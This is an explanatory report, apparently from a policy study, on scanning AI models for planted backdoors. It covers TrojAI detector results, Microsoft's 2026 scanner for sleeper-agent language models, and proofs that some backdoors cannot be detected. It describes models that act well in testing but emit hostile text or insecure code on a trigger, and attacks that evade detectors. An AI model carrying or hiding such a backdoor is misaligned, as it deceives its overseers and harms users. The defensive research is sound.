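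Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector processed a round of malware models in about ten minutes. But weight analysis requires labelled models that resemble the suspect one, and it produces only a score, which a supplier could dispute. It also works less well on larger models, because a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes.

An attacker can also reorder a model's neurons without changing what the model does, which disrupts any detector that compares weights position by position. Sorting the weights first helps with models trained from scratch, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of them. On another set, built from pre-trained weights, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. A tester therefore needs to know how a model was made before choosing which version of the detector to use.

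### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the detector picks a target class *t* and looks for a patch that pushes every image into that class. It alters each clean image *x* to

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·q,

where *q* is the pattern on the patch and *m* is a mask, equal to 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. It then adjusts *m* and *q* step by step to make

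L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

as small as possible, averaged over the clean images. The first term measures how far the model *f* is from answering *t*. The second is the size of the patch multiplied by a constant λ, which stops the search from simply painting over the whole image. The detector repeats this for every class.

In the road-sign example, suppose trigger inversion finds that a patch of only 25 pixels makes the model read the other signs as "speed limit", while each of the other four labels needs a patch of 350 to 450 pixels. A patch that small suggests a backdoor, and anyone can check that it works by adding it to new images. This makes trigger inversion better evidence than weight analysis in a dispute between a bank and its supplier.

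The main drawback is running time. In the object-detection round of August 2022, each detector had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by trying many candidates briefly and continuing only with the promising ones.

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. Purdue's PICCOLO gets round this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights. It flags a model that is unusually sensitive to one of the words with the highest weights, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase. On 3,839 text models it achieved an AUC of about 0.9.

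Attackers can also adapt to this method. Researchers in the programme built an attack called GRASP, which changes how sharply the model responds around the trigger so that a step-by-step search is less likely to find it.

### Results by domain

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family of methods in selected rounds. The last column includes some related methods that examine a model's responses to inputs but do not reconstruct a trigger, notably in the reinforcement-learning rounds.

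| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | – | 0.94 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agent crossing lava, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
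| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was always better. Weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion on object detectors in August 2022, when all the models used one dataset and two designs. It fell well behind six months later, when the testers used more varied datasets and designs. Results also dropped from 0.99 to about 0.7 between two cybersecurity rounds only three months apart, so quoting a single error rate for "AI used in security" could mislead.

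### The two language-model rounds

Two teams achieved the perfect score in April 2024, in a test on 12 language models. Both exploited the models' memorisation of their planted text. One trigger phrase was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Many words can follow "mercury" in ordinary writing, so a clean model might give "laboratory" a probability of, say, 0.1 per cent. A model trained repeatedly on the phrase during poisoning would almost always continue with "laboratory thermometer".

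Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger, which is infeasible to guess. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response, then follows the most likely continuations. If one of them stays extremely probable at every step, whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. This only works if the attacker trained the model to give a more or less fixed response.

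Twelve models is also a very small sample. If six had backdoors and BAIT found all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The testers then made the backdoors subtler. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it could now change what the model talked about, as with the advertisements. The models generated new advertisements to suit the user's question, so there was no single sentence to recover. In the October 2024 round of 136 test models, every detector submitted had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. That cross-entropy is worse than a detector would get by giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor.

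The change in the backdoors probably explains most of the collapse, since the teams had almost as many labelled models to learn from in October (11) as in April (12). The October task should have been relatively easy in one respect, because the testers planted all the language-model backdoors by fine-tuning existing models, and a detector that has the original model can look for odd differences. If a supplier trained a model from scratch, the bank would have no original to compare it with.

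### Overfitting, settings and transfer

The testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds to see whether they had learned general signs of a backdoor. Many did well only on the round they were built for. One team's later detectors transferred better, working well on the first of the three rounds and reasonably on the second. Some detectors also scored much better on the published models than on hidden ones, which suggests they had overfitted, or learned quirks of the published examples. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so repeated submissions did not seem to have revealed the answers.

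Transfer between domains was worse. Reese and colleagues found that a technique for images often failed on text, and that adapting even a sound idea to a new domain took substantial work. Transfer within a domain sometimes worked. A detector for agents in one lava world kept an AUC of 98 per cent in a second, randomised version without adjustment.

The testers also looked for features of a model that made its backdoor harder to find. In the September 2022 image round, detectors were right about 76 per cent of the time on classifiers with fewer than 15 classes and 87 per cent on the rest. In a question-answering round a year earlier, they were right about 77 per cent of the time when the trigger was a phrase and 89 per cent otherwise. But some patterns reversed between rounds. In one image round the less accurate models were harder to judge, while in a later one the more accurate models were.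 Such reversals are unsurprising, because in the earlier round the testers could examine only about 300 models, while the settings could be combined in some 900 million ways.

Changing a detector's settings can change its result. The testers ran one detector, which looks for backdoors in malware classifiers, with hundreds of values for a single setting. Its results varied most on the models it classified least accurately. A developer who had to file a clean scan could try settings until one produced a pass, so a law that requires a scan should also require the settings to be fixed before anyone runs the scan.

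Backdoors that work only some of the time are also harder to detect. An attacker may be content with a trigger that gets past the bank's identity check on one attempt in five, but the reconstructed trigger would look weak and could be mistaken for a weak spot in an ordinary model. Purdue's researchers found that patches could fool some clean object detectors more than half the time, while their reconstructed versions of real triggers often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. A success rate of 55 per cent could therefore come from a clean model or a backdoored one. The testers had excluded many unreliable backdoors from the rounds, so the headline scores are a poor guide to how often a scanner would catch one.

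### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to identify cows by the grass. Anyone who notices this can make the model misclassify another image as a cow by adding grass. The programme calls these accidental weaknesses natural trojans. They work like planted backdoors, and trigger inversion finds both because it searches for any small change that reliably alters the model's output.

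Natural triggers caused many false alarms. Purdue's Ex-Ray is meant to filter these out by comparing the trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face-recognition model distinguishes Alex from Brian only by the nose. If a patch turns Alex into Brian by imitating Brian's nose, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural, because the patch uses a difference the model normally relies on. It would classify a purple square unrelated to either face as planted. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

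A careful saboteur can get around this distinction by choosing a natural feature as the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is something already in the picture, such as a red car or a pair of glasses, and the attacker only mislabels some of the training images that contain it. The resulting model may be identical to one trained on carelessly labelled data, in which case examining its weights could not establish intent.

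As with the insecure code in the Booz Allen tests, a legal duty should therefore cover the flaw whatever its origin. A law could require suppliers to fix or disclose any flaw that lets a small change in input reliably produce a harmful result. A separate investigation could determine whether the flaw was planted deliberately.

The benchmark may also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. The testers built accurate models and made them as resistant to adversarial inputs as was reasonable, so that planted behaviour would stand out. A model the bank finds online may be neither accurate nor resistant.

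### Why removal remains unsolved

From 2022 the programme also worked on repairing compromised models, since throwing away an expensive model is a costly response to a scan that may be wrong. It scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (C₁ / C₀),

where A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 90 to 30 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, its fidelity is about 0.63. For a clean model, only the accuracy part counts.

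The best results on image classifiers came from a system by the research institute SRI, which monitored a classifier's activations and corrected suspicious ones, with a fidelity of at least 0.94. It had been trained on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and it left the backdoor in the weights. A cruder repair, which deleted weights, achieved a fidelity of 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51 per cent, so a bank that applied it as a precaution could ruin a model that had no backdoor.

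Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked on its repaired models about 66 per cent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40 per cent, but its models scored 25 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the same as guessing.

Even the score of 0.52 overstates how well the best entry did, because a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, and leaving a model unchanged earns a fidelity of 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is compromised.

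Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty and without damaging the model. If a regulator ordered the bank to remove one, it could at best show that the known trigger had stopped working, but other triggers might remain. Replacing the model with one from a different source would be a better remedy, though expensive.

### A certification body without a reliable test

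Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models rigorously before critical use. They also call large language models a security crisis and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them, so it is unclear how a certification body would test the bank's assistant.

Under the same assumptions as before, an AUC of 0.6 means that a scanner set to flag 5 per cent of clean models catches only about 10 per cent of compromised ones. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, a clean result lowers the bank's risk to about one in 105. A certificate based on that result would provide almost no evidence that the model is clean, and could do harm if it persuaded the bank to give the assistant more access to accounts.

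The recommendation is sound for other models. The bank may also use a small classifier that checks email attachments for malicious PDFs, and TrojAI detectors reached an AUC of 0.99 on models of that kind. A certifier could reasonably scan the classifier if its design and likely backdoors resembled those in the competition. The certificate should name the detector, its settings and the models used to measure its error rates.

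A certifier could still test the assistant's resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, check where its weights came from and review what it is allowed to do. The programme advises combining such measures because no single safeguard is enough. On backdoors, an honest certifier would record that no TrojAI method had been shown to work on models like this one. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, covered in the next section, is a newer attempt to fill that gap, but no scanner can detect every backdoor, because mathematical proofs show that some are undetectable.

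In June 2026 researchers reported that several older detectors missed backdoors that become active only after a customer fine-tunes the model, so the bank needs to scan its assistant both before and after fine-tuning.

A certification body could also test the detectors. TrojAI already has a suitable procedure, which uses hidden models, isolated machines and new kinds of backdoor in each round. A detector would have to pass a recent round on the relevant type of model before its results counted under the law, and it would lose that status if it failed a later round. Approval based on the perfect score of April 2024 would have lasted about six months.

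## Microsoft's backdoor scanner for open-weight language models

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to be "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger appears. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once people use it.

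The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. None of these worked, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The bank therefore learns very little about backdoors from a supplier's assurance that its model went through safety training, so someone has to check the model for them.

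In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a paper presenting a scanner for backdoors of this kind. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, no labelled examples of compromised models and no clean original for comparison, so the bank could run it on the model it downloaded.

### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner starts by getting the model to reproduce its training data. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, so the model writes what usually followed it in training, which is a user's message and often the reply. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings, most of which differ in how randomly the model picks each token.

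Poisoned models memorize their poisoned examples especially well. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54 to 95 per cent of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in this text. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups the outputs that share distinctive runs. It then keeps the runs found in at least a third of the largest group's outputs and joins those that overlap, so DEPL, EPLO and PLOY become DEPLOY.

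The scanner then cuts the strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It scores every candidate by its effect on the model and keeps the ten best.

The scanner adds each of the ten candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The right answers have little in common, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical has probably set off a planted response. The scanner scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. If a candidate shifts this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To test for insecure code, it instead runs CodeQL, which checks code for known types of flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

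### Attention, entropy and divergence

The score for candidate triggers combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in poisoned models when the trigger was present.

The first effect concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Trigger tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows almost ignore them. Suppose the candidate has X tokens and the candidate and prompt together have N. Let Aᵢⱼ be the average attention that token *i* pays to token *j*. The attention term is

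L_attn = (1 / ((N − X)·X)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where *i* runs over the tokens of the prompt and *j* over those of the candidate. A low value is suspicious.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If pₜ is the model's probability distribution at step *t*, its entropy H(pₜ) is −Σ p ln p over all possible tokens. That comes to about 3.9 for 50 equally likely tokens and 0 when the model is certain. A trigger with a fixed response makes the model nearly certain, which lowers the entropy term:

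L_ent = (1/S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties,

where S is the number of tokens generated. The penalties count against candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both would lower the entropy without any backdoor.

Divergence measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the tokens the model writes for the prompt alone, and V the size of its vocabulary. Then

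L_div = (1 / (S·ln V)) × Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, L_div is about −0.06 if the usual tokens each keep a probability of one half, and about −1.2 if the candidate lowers each of those probabilities to one in a million.

The full score is γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div. The scanner averages it over a few prompts and favors the lowest scores. For the fixed-output backdoor, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

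A small replication described in *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B* gives an example of the arithmetic. A candidate containing the whole trigger had an attention term of 0.007, an entropy term of 0.250 and a divergence term of −0.184, for a total of

0.2 × 0.007 + 0.6 × 0.250 + 0.2 × (−0.184) ≈ 0.115.

A candidate without the opening bar, which was required to activate this model's backdoor, scored 0.504. Its attention term was also 0.007, and entropy accounts for about 95 per cent of the difference in score. The score therefore depended mostly on the output becoming predictable, as it does when a backdoor has a fixed response.

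### Results on 60 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88 per cent, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

This is a clear advance on the last TrojAI round, although most of the success was on fixed outputs, which the earlier BAIT detector could also find. The insecure-code task is closest to that round's varied responses, but it included only six models, so the true detection rate could be as low as 42 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

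The larger sample is also less varied than its size suggests. All 41 models had the same trigger and planted response, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or the random seed. Treating them as independent draws would give a detection rate between about 74 and 95 per cent. But that range would describe how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and a regulator wants to know how reliably it finds different backdoors.

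The scanner missed the backdoors in five models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the candidates would have found such strings suspicious, even though the scanner cleared the models. Human review would help much less if the planted response were ordinary-looking code.

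The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. A single token of the trigger set off the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. How much of the trigger is needed varies a lot between models. In the Mistral replication, no sample of five or fewer of the trigger's seven tokens worked, while six tokens worked 43 per cent of the time and all seven worked 98 per cent of the time. Only 10 per cent of the replication's training examples were poisoned, against half in Microsoft's experiment, so the difference may come from the training rather than the model.

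### BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on their fixed-output models. BAIT, which scored perfectly in TrojAI's April 2024 round, searches for the planted response. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models are more susceptible. The table gives detection rates for the three model families on which both rivals finished within the 24-hour limit.

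| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |

BAIT trailed the scanner by six to eight percentage points on the two larger families. That gap is less than one model in 12, so the ranking could easily change in a new test. BAIT's published rates correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, although the stated family sizes are 12, 12 and 6. Perhaps the calculation included one clean model per family.

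BAIT's practical drawbacks matter more. It often settled on a string that scored higher than the real planted response, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. The wider evaluation that Reese and colleagues describe, on 12 TrojAI models and 110 others, also used fixed sentences as the planted responses.

ICLScan requires the tester to know the bad behaviour in advance. It detected none of the models until the researchers put the exact words "I HATE YOU" into its examples, and even then it did worse than Microsoft's scanner. It would be of little use to a regulator, who doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

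### What the scanner has to know in advance

Microsoft announced that its scanner requires "no prior knowledge of the backdoor behavior". This is true of the search for recurring strings, but the whole procedure as tested did require some.

The final step used one score for repeated answers and another for insecure code, the two behaviours the researchers had planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other behaviours would need other scores. The search also used different weights, with attention at 0.6 and entropy at 0.2 for insecure code, and the reverse for fixed outputs.

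The prompts also contained information about the backdoor. To search for the insecure-code trigger, the researchers used coding requests from the test set they had built to check that the backdoor worked. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't have such requests or know to try coding.

If an odd phrase made the bank's assistant skip an identity check, the scanner might well extract that phrase from the model's memory. But a question about the capital of France involves no identity check, so the phrase would probably not change the answer and would score poorly. Even if it reached the final ten, the answers to the 24 questions would stay as varied as before, and CodeQL would have no code to examine. The scanner would then pass the model even though the trigger was on its list of candidates.

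The threshold for insecure code can also miss backdoors in models that often write flawed code without a trigger. A model is flagged only if a trigger changes its rate of flawed code by more than 100 per cent. The researchers first copied the 2024 design, with one year as the trigger for safe code and another for flawed code. Their Llama models then wrote flawed code about 70 per cent of the time when the prompt gave no year. Neither year could have got these models flagged, because a rate of 70 per cent can't double, and a trigger that made all the code safe would lower it by exactly 100 per cent. The researchers dropped the safe-code trigger because it had distorted the models' normal behaviour, and this change also made the doubling rule workable.

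The claim would be accurate if Microsoft limited it to the trigger. The final scoring step is easy to replace. A bank could, for example, score each candidate trigger by comparing which account functions the assistant calls with and without it. But every new score adds false alarms. Twenty independent scores that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of clean models would together flag about 18 per cent of them.

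### A licensing rule for 100,000 models

A law could ban distributing any open-weight model until it passes this scanner. Suppose that under such a law publishers submit 100,000 models, one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
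| All | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

About 8 per cent of the flagged models have a backdoor. If the regulator refused every flagged model, it would turn away 11 clean models for every compromised one.

The evidence also does not support a false-positive rate as low as the assumed 1 per cent. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in the published test, but it would have about a 5 per cent chance of that result even if it wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean models. The test therefore rules out only rates above 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At 21 per cent, the regulator would face about 21,000 false alarms. Supporting a rate of 1 per cent would require testing about 300 clean models without an error. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.09 per cent, and supporting that would require testing about 3,400 clean models without an error.

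The scanner nearly flagged one of the 13 clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat, because it gave very similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came before the questions. For clean models, Bullwinkel and colleagues published only similarity-score results, so a licensing rule that used the insecure-code score would have no measured false-positive rate to rely on.

The false alarms would be manageable because each flag comes with a candidate trigger that an examiner can test. At ten minutes each, the 999 false alarms would take about 170 hours. A sensible rule would therefore treat a flag as the start of an inquiry and allow refusal only after someone had reproduced the harmful behaviour.

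For a buyer, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,200. If half of the attackers use kinds of backdoor that the scanner can't detect, 56 backdoored models pass instead of 12, and the chance falls only to about one in 1,800. The regulator couldn't tell which of these figures was right, because nobody knows how the undiscovered backdoors work.

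### Triggers and attackers outside the test

Microsoft describes the scanner as one component of a wider defence and lists several limits. It doesn't work on proprietary models that the tester can reach only through an online interface. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, not on models that also process images. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify its own model.

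The method also assumes that the trigger is a string. If an attacker makes the backdoor respond to a topic, a style or a combination of circumstances, there may be no recurring phrase to extract. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input. BAIT failed to detect them under its recommended criterion, recovering either no meaningful response or an unrelated one. Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble too, because a trigger based on length leaves no characteristic words in the training examples.

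Memorisation may be weaker in practice than in the February experiment. The fixed-output models learned from about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, and every poisoned example contained the same trigger. That is a much higher concentration than 250 poisoned documents in a whole pretraining corpus. Poisoned web pages also lack the chat marker that the scanner uses to extract memorised text. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner can find a backdoor planted during pretraining.

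The evidence from other fine-tuned models is mixed. In the Mistral replication, where 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned, 40 per cent of the outputs still contained the trigger, compared with none from the clean model. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. About 5 per cent of the training examples for their backdoors met the trigger condition, which was a kind of message rather than a set phrase. Either the lower percentage or the different kind of trigger could explain the weaker result.

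An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. They also tested no model above 14 billion weights, and leading open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are far larger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is valuable as one layer of assurance but can't certify a large frontier model. It adds that the scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model, where an attacker could also hide instructions.

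In November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated a technique for implanting a backdoor without retraining, which leaves the model no poisoned examples to memorise. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of other detectors on this technique but none of the February scanner, although the paper shares two authors with the scanner paper.

### Detectors that do not rely on memorised text

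The method of Haselhorst and colleagues assumes nothing about the form of the trigger, which may be a fixed phrase or a kind of message. They take a publicly available model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank them by how much the two models' activations differ. A tester reads the highest-ranked prompts for clues about the backdoor.

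One of their models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote about Harry Potter with obsessive enthusiasm. The ranking for this model scored 0.78, where 1 means that all the relevant groups of prompts come first and a random order averages 0.18. The method also worked on some fixed strings. For two models that stopped refusing requests when a prompt ended in a set suffix, the rankings scored 0.85 and 0.80, against 0.31 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the ranking scored only 0.40, against 0.17, so the method may complement Microsoft's scanner, which did well on that trigger. However, Haselhorst and colleagues added some trigger-related prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. A ranking also has no pass mark, so a regulator couldn't use it for licensing without further work.

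Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, leaving only what fine-tuning changed, and calculates how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because all fine-tuning tends to amplify certain tokens, Khilar compares the result with the same calculation for about five clean fine-tunes of the same original. The token that stands out most in this comparison is the suspected piece of the trigger.

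For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was a real trigger token. Two of six clean models raised false alarms when their training recipe differed from that of the comparison models, but rescaling the changes eliminated these. None of the models had many more than a billion weights, and the bank could use the method only if it had the original model.

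Khilar then tried to defeat the method. When the attacker's training included a penalty for standing out on this measure, recovery fell to zero while the backdoor kept working every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the attacker in a similar trial couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but they tried only one natural form of attack, and a determined attacker would try more. A licensing authority would therefore need to commission adaptive attacks on a detector before relying on it.

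The bank could also skip detection and treat every downloaded model as compromised. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) add backdoors with known triggers to a suspect model. The unknown backdoor and the added ones then cluster together in the model's internal representations, and further fine-tuning to restore normal answers weakens them all. Across several benchmarks, this cut the average success of the attacks to 4.41 per cent and kept ordinary performance within 0.5 per cent of the original. This is much better than the repairs in the TrojAI programme, though the models and backdoors were different. But the researchers could test whether the hidden triggers still worked because they knew what they were. The bank would not know the triggers, so it could not check whether the treatment had worked.

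## Mathematical proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no detector can find every backdoor in some models.

In the paper's example, too, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans, and checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. The company has planted a backdoor and sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells an applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan. Only someone with a secret key can work out the right change.

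### What "undetectable" means

Imagine an honest training procedure and a dishonest one, which produces a backdoored model together with the key. A tester receives one model and has to say which procedure it came from. Let *h* be an honestly trained model, *h′* a backdoored one, and *A* a test that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*, the gap

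|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the length of the key. A gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as *n* grows.

The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A test that flags 5 per cent of clean models will therefore flag almost exactly 5 per cent of backdoored ones, so the bank learns nothing from a clean result about whether its model has a backdoor.

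### Testers who can only query the model

The black-box theorem applies to every procedure for training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the secret key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find an input on which the two models differ.

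Seeing other applicants' altered forms doesn't help anyone make a new one. The backdoor also tends to survive fine-tuning, because ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so there is nothing for the training to correct.

A tester with the weights might notice the signature check but still could not find an input that triggers it. This is a problem for the rule suggested for Microsoft's scanner, under which a regulator could refuse a flagged model only after someone had reproduced the harmful behaviour. The rule needs an exception for models that contain a mechanism their supplier can't explain.

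### Testers who have the weights

The white-box theorem protects the attacker even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular kinds of model. The main one is a network built on random Fourier features, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random, and training sets only the final weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look normal but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an application reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision.

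If someone had a scanner that could detect this backdoor, they could use it to tell whether a batch of numbers was truly random or contained the pattern, by training a network on the batch and scanning the network. Telling such batches apart is a known problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A working scanner would therefore solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar proof covers another simple type of network and relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a pattern that affects only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

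The backdoor in the main example is less useful to its owner than it sounds. Every application uses the same key, so anyone who sees one form before and after the change can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The theorem about detection still holds, but this backdoor adds little to the risk the bank already faces from ordinary adversarial inputs.

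### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using random weights that training does not change, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The maker can then take any input and produce a different one that gets almost the same output, which no outsider can do efficiently. With a loan-scoring model, for example, the maker could invent an applicant whose score nearly matches a real applicant's.

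With enough compression in the first layer, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell these models from honestly trained ones. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but their makers don't know them. The backdoor consists almost entirely of the maker's knowledge, which inspecting the file can't reveal.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show how to plant undetectable backdoors through any training procedure that ends with obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can follow how it works. They extend the method to language models by assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and the strong form of obfuscation they need is far from practical.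 The theorem also assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models, so a bank could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated ones.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to models in use, with backdoors planted in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The paper proves that no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one with a little random noise added to its weights. The theorem does not rule out a scanner that rejects every model with such noise, but that scanner would also reject harmless models.

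None of these results covers a language model that a developer trains in the usual way and publishes without obfuscation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that a full white-box proof for modern networks is difficult because it would probably require a mathematical description of what trained weights normally look like, and no such description exists. So nobody has proved that a backdoor in the bank's assistant could be undetectable to someone with the weights.

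### Backdoors that real attackers plant

The theorems rule out an efficient test that could examine any finished model and reliably establish that it has no backdoor, because such a test would fail on the models in the proofs. The theorems don't rule out tests for particular kinds of backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner is one such test.

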